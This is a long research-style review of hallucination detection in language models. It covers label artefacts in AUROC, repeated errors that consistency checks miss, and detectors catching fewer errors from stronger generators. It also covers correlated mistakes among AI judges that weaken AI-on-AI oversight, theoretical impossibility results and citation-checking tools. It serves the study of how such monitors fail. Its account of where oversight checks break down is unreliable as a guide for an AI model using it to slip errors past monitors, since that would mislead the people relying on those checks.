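Labelling answers by their word overlap with a reference can inflate a detector's score, as described earlier. *The Illusion of Progress* shows that this labelling can also change which detector looks best. The table gives more results for the same Mistral answers. Eigenscore and effective rank measure patterns in the model's internal states.

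| Detector | AUROC with word-overlap labels | AUROC with GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With the overlap labels, semantic entropy was the worst of the three. With GPT-4o-mini's more reliable labels, it was the best.

One problem is that the overlap measure penalises long answers. It combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer with the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. Answers that score below 0.3 usually count as hallucinations. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital city of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine." Only one of the answer's 12 words matches, so the combined score is 2/13, or 0.15, and this correct answer is labelled a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every correct answer of more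 than five words is mislabelled in this way.

Any detector whose score rises with answer length will look accurate on labels like these. The paper reports that simple rules based on the average length of the sampled answers, or on how much their length varied, could match or beat elaborate detectors such as semantic entropy. Showing the model five example answers reduced the distortion, probably because its own answers then looked more like the reference answers.

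Length doesn't explain the results on prepared answers, though. Lee and colleagues found that a detector using only the length of each answer had an AUROC of at most 0.61 on their three datasets, far below the probes' scores. Length could have affected the self-detection results more, because Roy and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from details such as punctuation and articles. A right answer inside a longer sentence would have counted as wrong.

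### Errors that repeat

Repeated answers can reveal an error only if the answers disagree. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) measured how often they do in *The Detectability Gap*. They asked four models questions from three factual datasets, three times each, and counted a hallucination when none of the three responses contained the correct answer. They called the hallucination "Ghost" if at least two of the wrong answers matched and "Flickering" if all three differed.

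One model was asked three times which sport Masahito Noto plays and answered "baseball" each time, but he plays football. The semantic entropy of those answers is zero, as it would be if all three had been "football". When asked who composed "The Mission", the same model answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors". The composer was Ennio Morricone, and any method based on disagreement between answers would flag these three.

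Darshan and colleagues used disagreement between a model's answers to distinguish hallucinations from correct responses. Across models and datasets, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.34 to 0.55 when the model repeated the same wrong answer. A score below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked a repeated error as less suspect than a correct response. This can happen because the researchers counted a question as correct if any of the three answers was right, so some "correct" cases also contained disagreement.

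The table gives the results for the trivia questions. The overall AUROC is calculated from the other columns as the average of the two scores, weighted by how common each kind of error is.

| Model | Repeated share of errors | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Dream 7B | 30% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
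| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

Disagreement works much better overall for Dream than for LLaDA because Dream repeats fewer of its errors. It works no better for Dream on repeated errors or on unrepeated ones. If a new version of a model repeated more of its errors, the same detector would appear to get worse even if it detected each kind as well as before.

Darshan and colleagues point out that their method creates some of the gap between the two kinds of error. They sorted the errors by how much the answers agreed, then tested a detector that measures how much the answers disagree, and the two measures are almost perfectly correlated. To check whether the gap was real, they kept the same groups but scored the answers by word overlap between the full responses and by similarity in meaning. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29, but repeated errors were still harder to detect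 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

These scores still came from the same three responses that defined the groups. For LLaDA, the researchers also collected 18 answers to each of 50 questions per dataset. They used nine answers to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap remained on two datasets but almost disappeared on the third, PopQA, when they compared responses by meaning.

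They also trained a detector that doesn't compare answers, using LLaDA and Dream. These are diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in the tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The detector used when each token became fixed and how confident the model was around that point. For LLaDA, repeated errors were harder to detect on all three datasets. For Dream, the difference was clear on only one. The detector still had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors, so it can help identify some errors that comparing answers misses. Simple confidence wasn't enough to do this. On trivia questions, LLaDA's average confidence was 0.951 when it was right and 0.950 when it was wrong.

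The share of errors that are repeated depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. When the researchers required each answer to imply the other, as semantic entropy does, this share fell across the three datasets from 65–77% to 20–44% for LLaDA, from 59–77% to 23–42% for Qwen, from 62–67% to 37–56% for Llama and from 16–30% to 7–20% for Dream. Some repeated errors may not be false claims. In one of the paper's examples, Llama was asked about a cathedral's religion and replied three times that there were several cathedrals and it couldn't tell.

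Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. Of the 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream failed, LLaDA repeated an error while Dream's answers varied on 181, and the reverse happened on only 17. When asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA named *Bleak House* three times, but Dream gave three different wrong answers.

All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and have been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show whether repetition increases with size or with post-training. Post-training may increase it, since the models that Song and colleagues repeatedly trained on their own accepted answers seemed to settle on fewer answers. Grading that rewards the single best guess could have the same effect. To test this directly, researchers would need to count repeated errors in small and large models from the same family, before and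 after post-training.

### Uncertainty and recorded knowledge

Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT, token confidence and Liu and colleagues' distances all measure uncertainty, which indicates how easily the model could have given a different answer. This is useful when the model's errors are guesses, but none of these measures checks the answer against the facts.

Probes may also detect knowledge stored in the model. If the model has learned that Dickens's unfinished novel is *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* and is then given text saying it is *Bleak House*, its activations may reflect the conflict. Lee and colleagues' results on prepared answers fit this explanation. Averaged over their three datasets, probes achieved an AUROC of 0.95, compared with only 0.53 for a score based on how improbable the words were under the model. The results don't rule out that the false answers also differ from the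 true ones in style.

An answer is less likely to contradict what a model has learned when the model wrote the answer itself, because a model that has learned a fact well will usually reproduce it. The remaining errors are mostly about facts the model has learned badly, wrongly or not at all. This may be why probes do much worse on a model's own answers, and why token confidence can match the probes on those answers.

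Neither internal states nor repeated answers can expose a falsehood that the model has learned in the same way as a fact. Suppose many web pages give the same wrong birthday for a scientist and none gives the right one. The model will state that date every time with high confidence, so its semantic entropy will be zero. Its activations will also resemble those for any other well-learned birthday, so a probe trained on other people's birthdays can't tell that this one is wrong. Someone could add this error to the probe's training data only if they already knew the date was wrong.

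Popular misconceptions can be easier to detect because the training text often includes the correction too. A model may then repeat a misconception when asked but still recognise the true answer when it reads it, which would help explain the high scores on TruthfulQA. Rare falsehoods that nobody has corrected lack this advantage and could be harder to detect in larger models. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, larger models learned invented facts faster, so a larger model could consistently state a false date that a small model would only guess at.

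## How errors change as the generating model improves

When a company replaces its chatbot with a better one, the new chatbot makes fewer errors, but the company's detector may catch a smaller share of them. Whether users see fewer errors depends on which change is larger. A better detector can help, but less so if it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot.

### A grid of generators and detectors

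Zhou and colleagues found that detectors catch a smaller share of errors when the generator is stronger. Each of 15 models judged answers from all 15, on 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Strong models tend to fail on harder problems, which could by itself make their errors harder to catch. To rule this out, the researchers calculated the share of errors caught using only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts.

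As a detector, Qwen2.5 72B caught 68% of the wrong maths answers by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3 32B. Nearly all the other detectors also caught a smaller share of errors from stronger generators, in all three subject areas. They accepted more of the correct answers too, usually over 70% from weak generators and close to 100% from the strongest, so the missed errors partly reflect a greater tendency to accept any answer. But acceptance of correct answers rose only slightly, while the share of errors caught fell sharply, so the detectors were also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when the generator was stronger.

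The pattern held with a 235-billion-parameter detector and with differently worded instructions. Two detectors that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also caught fewer errors from stronger generators, although the decline looks milder in the paper's charts. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern with newer models and harder mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged individual steps in solutions by all three, and each was best at catching errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

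### Fewer obvious mistakes

Zhou and colleagues think stronger models' errors are harder to catch because fewer of them are obvious. They had GPT-4.1-mini search about 99,000 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These flaws became rarer as the generating models got stronger.

In one problem, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the model has to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36, or 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, then counted an odd sum as even and gave a probability of 1. Qwen2.5 72B, the detector, identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and gave 25/36, but made no other mistakes. Qwen accepted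 this answer, even though it had solved the problem correctly when judging Llama's.

GPT-4o's mistake was an omission. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were harder for both people and models to detect than contradictions or invented claims, probably because an omission leaves no false sentence to point to.

This explanation fits reasoning errors better than factual errors. A weak model's invented birthday can look just as plausible as a strong model's, so the stronger model may have no obvious mistakes to avoid. Every problem in the grid has a checkable answer, and the knowledge questions were multiple choice, so the results may not apply to invented details in a long answer.

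### When a stronger detector helps

The benefit of a stronger detector depends on how hard the problem is. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by its average solve rate across 15 models. The table gives approximate figures comparing pairs of detectors on maths problems.

| Average success rate on the problems | Detectors | Problems each solves itself | Balanced accuracy as detector |
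|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 32B | 40% and 60% | 70% for both |
| 40–50% | A weaker model and Qwen3 32B | 50% and 80% | 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% | Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B | Nearly 100% for both | 10 points apart |

Detectors often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, their own solution may be wrong, which leads them to reject correct answers. In one group of hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own working for 39% of the correct answers it rejected.

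This can make a detector worse than random guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the detector always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts a wrong answer only if that answer matches the detector's own. If the generator's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, the detector rejects half of them, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. On the hardest reasoning problems, the detectors' balanced accuracy did fall below 50%.

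GPT-4o's lead over the weaker detector, Qwen2.5 7B, shrank as the generators improved. On the reasoning problems, both detectors caught less than half of the strongest generator's errors, and Qwen2.5 7B caught slightly more than GPT-4o.

### Different models, same mistakes

A detector will probably accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time in a group of 71 models, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a group of 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

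Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, and so did accurate models from different companies. A regression on the 71 models predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time.

The same study also used individual models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each model overrated less accurate models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it couldn't answer itself. An old detector that relies on its own answers will therefore raise false alarms on the questions where a new generator has improved.

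Two accurate models agree more often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adjusted for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure is 0 if two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree. They compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions didn't seem to explain the trend.

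Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

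Three 2026 frontier models also share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. They were right 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% for five small open models. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for the small models. (A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors give no information about another's, and 1 means the models are wrong on exactly the same pairs.)

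Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation, *ρ*, into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as *n* real ones:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The three frontier models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3/2.12). Adding small open models makes the panel's errors more independent, but doesn't always make its majority vote more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to about 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

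### Are they really mistakes?

Wrong reference labels could explain part of this trend, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and several judges are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors. When they are scored against these labels, the correlation between any two judges' measured errors is about 0.33. For judges that are right only 67% of the time, it is less than 0.02.

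Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation. But they tested this on the small open models, where wrong labels should have little effect anyway. The frontier models' correlation of 0.56 is higher than wrong labels would produce in this example, so wrong labels probably don't explain all of it. They could also exaggerate the fall in error recall in the grid, since some of the strongest generators' "errors" may be correct answers that the detectors were right to accept.

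How many errors models share also depends on the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on checking work against lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The figure for Hossain and colleagues' three frontier models would be about 42%, if overlap means the errors two models share as a proportion of all the errors either makes. A second frontier model can therefore be a useful check on some tasks, but a developer would have to measure how useful it is for each task.

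When the errors of pairs of models are only weakly correlated, every model can still get the same question wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 competition maths problems, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs predicted only about 2.3%. Voting among these models could not have solved those 17 problems, unless the answer key was wrong. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

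### Combining many weak detectors

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large group of imperfect detectors can be useful. Its system, Weaver, combines the scores of up to 33 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, giving more weight to the accurate ones and discarding the worst. Weighting matters because the detectors' success rates at picking a correct answer differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

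Weaver estimates each detector's accuracy mostly from how often the detectors agree. Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, and two equally accurate detectors make independent errors. If they agree on 68% of answers and do better than chance, each must be right 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With more detectors, Weaver can compare many pairs to estimate each detector's accuracy separately. It needs labels for only about 1% of the data, to estimate the share of correct answers.

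Weaver assumes that detectors make independent errors, given whether the answer is correct. If two detectors made all the same mistakes, they would always agree, and it would overestimate their accuracy. Evidence on shared errors suggests that this problem could grow as detectors improve.

Weaver still raised accuracy by an average of 14.5 percentage points when it chose among many answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each question, compared with taking the first answer. This brought Llama to about the level of o3-mini, a more expensive reasoning model from OpenAI. But choosing the best of many answers is easier than deciding whether a single answer is false. Weaver only has to rank one correct answer above the wrong ones, and it can't help if all the answers are wrong. This may be one reason it succeeded when simple majority votes had failed to help detect errors in single answers.

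### What reaches the user

A detector's precision can fall sharply even while users see far fewer errors. The table shows results for 10,000 outputs checked by a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate. The last row uses the lowest error recall quoted from the grid.

| Generator's error rate | Error recall | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision | Errors among passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
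| 20% | 80% | 1,600 | 400 | 800 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 80% | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% | 0.45% |
| 2% | 50% | 100 | 100 | 980 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 17% | 34 | 166 | 980 | 3% | 1.8% |

In the first two rows, precision falls from 67% to 14% only because errors are rarer. A reviewer now has to read about seven flagged outputs to find one error, instead of one or two. To keep precision at 67%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%. That rate did fall for stronger generators in the grid, so precision may not drop as far as it does in these rows.

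If error recall also falls to 50%, the detector really has got worse, but the error rate in the outputs users see still falls from 5.3% to 1.1%.

A smaller improvement in the generator can have the opposite result. If its error rate falls from 20% to only 15% while error recall falls from 80% to 50%, errors among passed outputs rise from 5.3% to 8.9%. In general, if *e* is the generator's error rate, *r* the error recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of errors among passed outputs is:

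*e*(1 − *r*) / [*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

If the false-alarm rate stays constant, users see fewer errors only if the ratio of wrong to right answers falls by a larger factor than the share of missed errors rises. When error recall falls from 68% to 17%, as it did for Qwen2.5 72B, the share of missed errors rises from 32% to 83%, a factor of 2.6. Cutting the generator's error rate from 20% to 2% more than offsets that rise, because it reduces the ratio of wrong to right answers by a factor of 12.

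Zhou and colleagues give an example where detection removed most of the benefit of a better generator. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors. Users would still have seen slightly fewer errors from the larger model.

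### Error rates in 2026

Current models' error rates can be near either end of the table, depending on the questions. In Chen's June 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was the best single model on a mix of established benchmarks, getting 7.7% of questions wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best on a harder set of multiple-choice questions, getting 15% wrong. These figures don't measure how often the models hallucinate in everyday use. On the questions described earlier about old share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to give the right answer 35% of the time, though some of those failures were refusals.

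Hallucinations seem much rarer in some specialised tests. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted responses about stroke care that lost marks for unsupported false information. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had none, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one. In October 2025, GPT-5 had two, Gemini 2.5 Pro had three and OpenAI's o3 had nine. These counts are too small to support a trend. Even a model with no hallucinations in 150 independent responses could have a true hallucination rate of about 2%.

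### Which trends can be extrapolated

The fall in error recall has the broadest support, at least for problems with checkable answers. It appeared across 15 generators and three subject areas, and *Hard2Verify* found it in newer models. The next generation of models will probably make errors that are even harder for today's detectors to catch. The speed of the fall is much less certain, because the grid compares models of different strengths instead of following one model family over time. The fall also can't continue at the same rate for long, since error recall was already down to 17% in one case.

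The evidence that shared mistakes are growing covers hundreds of models, but it comes mainly from multiple-choice questions from 2025 or earlier. Hossain and colleagues' figure for the 2026 frontier models is based on only three models with about 30 errors each, so it can't show how quickly shared mistakes are growing.

Instead of relying on these trends, a developer can check a random sample of the outputs that the detector passes. But the sample has to be larger as the generator improves. In a sample of 1,000 passed outputs, a developer would expect four or five errors at an error rate of 0.45% and eleven at 1.1%, a difference that random variation could obscure.

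## Undecidable questions, checkable answers and outside evidence

No detector of any size can judge every statement correctly, because for some kinds of question no method gives the right answer every time. But some answers are much easier to check than to find, and others come with evidence a detector can check. A detector that adds up numbers, reads a cited source or runs a program doesn't need to know the answer in advance, so it can catch mistakes it would have made itself. However, a gap in a database or a fault in a test can lead it to reject correct answers.

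### Why every detector is wrong somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, represent the truth as a function that gives one correct answer to every possible input. They define a language model as any program that always returns an answer, and say it hallucinates if its answer to at least one input is wrong. A detector that labels statements true or false is a program of this kind, so their argument covers detectors too.

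The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof starts with a list of detectors, D₁, D₂, D₃, …, and a list of all possible statements, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, …. The list of detectors can be infinite as long as a program can generate it. For example, it can include every detector whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. According to Xu and colleagues, all current language models fit this description.

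We can pair D₁ with *s*₁, D₂ with *s*₂ and so on, and define the truth so that each detector is wrong about its own statement. For example, if D₁ labels *s*₁ true, then *s*₁ is false, and if D₂ labels *s*₂ false, then *s*₂ is true. The table shows the first four detectors, with each one's verdict on its own statement in bold.

| | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | **True** | True | False | True |
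| D₂ | False | **False** | False | True |
| D₃ | False | True | **True** | True |
| D₄ | False | True | False | **False** |
| Truth | False | True | False | True |

Each detector is right about only three of these four statements. The same argument works however long the lists are. A bigger model or more training makes no difference, because the list already includes models of every size at every stage of training.

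So far, the proof guarantees only one error per detector. Pairing successive statements with detectors in the order D₁, D₁, D₂, D₁, D₂, D₃, and so on guarantees infinitely many, because each detector is then paired with infinitely many statements. For models that give open-ended answers, Xu and colleagues instead make the correct answer to the *n*th question different from the answers of all the first *n* models.

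Mohsin, Umer and colleagues argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that a second model can't eliminate a generator's hallucinations, because the same theorem applies to the second model. This is correct, since the two models together are another program on the list. But the theorem shows only that the pair must err somewhere, which is consistent with a corrector that removes 99% of the generator's errors.

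### Errors without an error rate

The proof defines the correct answers using the detectors' own verdicts, but a person's birthday doesn't depend on any detector's verdict. A detector with a complete and accurate register of births would judge every birthday correctly. The theorem would still hold, because the detector would fail in some other possible world. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version, in which every possible model fails against the same set of correct answers. No program can compute those answers, though, and nothing suggests that the questions people usually ask have uncomputable answers.

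The theorem also gives no failure rate. Suzuki and colleagues point out that infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A detector that fails on every question after the twentieth has infinitely many failures, but users will see one only about once in a million questions.

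Suzuki and colleagues also prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises the answers to short questions and returns nothing for the rest. The training data must be huge, because it has to include nearly every short question that could matter. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. The proof also assumes that every answer in the training data is acceptable. They use the program only to show that if hallucinations are common in practice, the cause must be the data or the training method, not the diagonal argument.

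A detector can also decline to give a verdict. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But if it ever answers a question outside its training examples, even after declining any number of others, they can construct a world in which that answer is wrong. They assume that the model has no information about the truth except its examples. A calculator can confirm that 17 × 24 is 408 without a stored example, because the rules of arithmetic allow only one answer. A detector can avoid errors by giving a verdict only when it has such a rule or other reliable evidence.

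### Programs that never stop

The objection that the truth is artificial doesn't apply to Turing's halting problem, because whether a program eventually stops doesn't depend on any detector. Mohsin and colleagues use the problem to prove that every model that has to answer yes or no makes infinitely many errors on such questions.

Suppose a detector were wrong about whether a program stops for only 50 programs. Someone could list the correct answers for those 50 in a table and check it before running the detector. The table and the detector together would correctly decide whether every program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument works for any finite number of errors, so any such detector must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

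A detector can easily judge many programs, so this result is again not an error rate. If a program stops, running it for long enough will prove it. Waiting can't prove that a program never stops, because it might still stop later. Sometimes a proof can show that a program never stops, as with one that only prints the same word forever, but no method finds such a proof in every case.

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, apply the halting problem to language models. They cite a result that a language model with external memory can simulate any program. No method can therefore predict, for every such model, whether it will stop generating text. They conclude that a model can't predict its own output, and so can't check it for errors beforehand.

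The result is about predicting text that doesn't exist yet, although it is sometimes described as a proof that self-detection is impossible. Commercial chatbots always stop because they have a maximum answer length, so a detector can wait for the finished answer.

In a separate argument about checking finished text, Banerjee and colleagues imagine a fact-checker that corrects a model's output until it matches an ideal model's. They show that no such checker can always succeed in a finite number of steps. However, the contradiction in their proof comes from programs that never produce an output, so there is no finished text to check. They also count any difference in spelling or wording from the ideal output as a hallucination, even if both outputs mean the same thing.

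One of their own examples shows that detection can be easy even when generation is impossible. They asked several chatbots to write a five-word sentence, put "Exactly five more words left" before it, put a similar count for ten words before that, and so on without end. The response would have no first word, so no chatbot can write it. But a detector can reject any response presented as complete, because every finite response is wrong.

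### Finding a solution and checking it

Many problems have solutions that are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. One example is finding a group of the numbers 13, 22, 31, 47, 58 and 64 that adds up to 133. There are 64 possible groups, counting the empty one. If a model proposes 13, 58 and 64, a detector can add them, get 135 and reject the answer. It can confirm a correct answer, such as 22, 47 and 64, the same way.

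With 60 numbers, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible groups, but checking a proposed group takes at most 59 additions. Faster methods don't try every group, but when the numbers are large, the worst-case time of every known method still grows exponentially with the length of the list. Computer scientists call the proposed group a certificate, meaning extra information that makes a correct answer quick to verify.

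How easy an answer is to check depends more on whether it comes with a certificate than on the kind of problem. If a model says that some group adds up to 133 without naming it, the detector has to find the group itself. A negative answer may have no short certificate. To confirm that no group of these six numbers adds up to 134, for example, a detector has to somehow rule out every group.

Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method can solve every problem of this kind in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Xu and colleagues note that if this is true, any language model with that limit on its computing time must get some of these problems wrong. Adding layers or training data doesn't remove the limit. A detector with the same limit can still check any group the model proposes, so in this case detection is easier than generation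 at every scale.

Karbasi and colleagues' theorem does not reflect this advantage, because their detector has unlimited computing power and could try every group without the certificate.

### Evidence for ordinary facts

The statement "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" has no certificate, because neither its wording nor any calculation can show whether the date is right. A detector must either have learned the birthday already or find it somewhere else. Extra reasoning helps only if the detector has already learned it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models located and corrected more of the false passages in one test set when they could reason before answering, partly because they recalled relevant knowledge.

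A larger model can store more facts, but its capacity is still finite. Mohsin and colleagues prove that for any model, some set of facts is too complex to reproduce without error. A detector that uses an outside source avoids this problem, because it only has to find the right entry and compare it with the claim.

The evidence a detector needs depends on the error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorts hallucinations by what a detector can use to find them: knowledge of the world, a source text, the response itself or the user's request. For instance, a response that gives one person two different birthdays contradicts itself, so a detector can flag it without knowing the correct date.

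The table lists four kinds of outside evidence that can serve as a certificate.

| Evidence | What a detector can check | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cited document | Whether the document supports the claim | The document |
| Search result or database | Whether a matching record exists | The record, or the search that failed to find one |
| Test suite | Whether a program gives the expected results | The expected results, or cases the tests leave out |
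| Formal proof | Whether every step follows from earlier ones | The translation of the claim into formal language |

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) proves that access to outside information can remove hallucinations completely. The model in the proof passes each question to an oracle, an imaginary source that is always right, and repeats what the oracle returns. The proof works because the paper defines the truth as whatever the oracle returns. Real search engines and databases contain errors, so the proof does not show that a model with access to them will stop hallucinating.

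Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, distinguishes between whether the evidence supports an answer and whether the answer is true. Given a fixed body of evidence, a detector can sometimes certify that an answer claims no more than the evidence supports, but the answer may still be false. If a biography misprints Kalai's birthday, a detector that relies on that biography will accept the misprint and flag the correct date.

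### Judges with a source text

When a detector has the source text, it can look for contradictions with that text instead of relying on what it has learned. *SIRIN* (2026), a collection of detection tools, includes a test on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers, summaries and texts written from structured data, each with its source. The table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors.

| Detector | Answers | Summaries | Text from structured data |
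|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| Probe on Qwen3 4B | 0.869 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained as a judge | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |

These scores compare outputs within a single task, so a detector can't raise them by recognising the task, as some earlier detectors may have done on RAGTruth. Even with the source, Qwen3 4B was only moderately better than chance at judging summaries without training. Training raised its scores by 0.14 to 0.28, putting them above those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on all three tasks. Labelled examples had a similar effect on small detectors in mathematics. Qwen3 4B may score lower on other datasets, since detectors trained on RAGTruth have often performed poorly elsewhere.

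A trained version of DeBERTa, an older text-classification model, had an F1 score of 78 on text from structured data, but its AUROC was 0.49, about the same as guessing.

Judges without evidence have done worse, with a balanced accuracy of at most 74% in Ren and colleagues' tests on real conversations. The difference doesn't measure how much a source text helps, because the errors, the detectors and the measure of success also differed. A fair test would give the same judge the same answers with and without the source.

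### Tools that check citations

References are among the easiest claims to check against outside evidence, because public databases list most published papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found fabricated references in 275 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2025, up from 20 in 2024.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found problems in 33. Some were unverifiable, and others had errors such as the wrong authors or a broken link. The precision figures in the table are calculated from their counts.

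| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalRef's precision was slightly below the 32% that a tool would get by flagging references at random. HalRef is designed for one conference's paper format, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Badalova and Mayr attribute many of the tools' mistakes to errors in extracting references from PDF files and to papers missing from the databases. The test used only three documents, too few to establish which tool is best.

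Other studies report far fewer false alarms. *GhostCite* (2026) checked 331,809 references that language models wrote on request and found no match in the databases for about half of them. The researchers examined 400 matched and 400 unmatched references by hand. All the matched ones were real, and 392 of the unmatched ones were fabricated. The models had written the references in a structured format, so the checker didn't have to extract them from a PDF.

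In all eight mistakes, the search had failed to find a real source, such as a web page or a poorly indexed paper. As with the groups of numbers, only a positive answer has a certificate. A matching record is good evidence that a paper exists, but a missing record doesn't prove that the paper was fabricated. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports the same pattern for a checker that used two databases. The checker was right about 97% of the references it labelled "existing" and 88% of those it labelled "fabricated". It labelled partial matches "unresolved", and a person could then examine them.

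Language models that rely on memory have a similar problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared 13 citation checkers and found that most of the models tested flagged too many papers published after their training data ended. Letting models look references up helped them catch a larger share of the errors but caused more false alarms. Across the 13 checkers, the false-alarm rate ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%.

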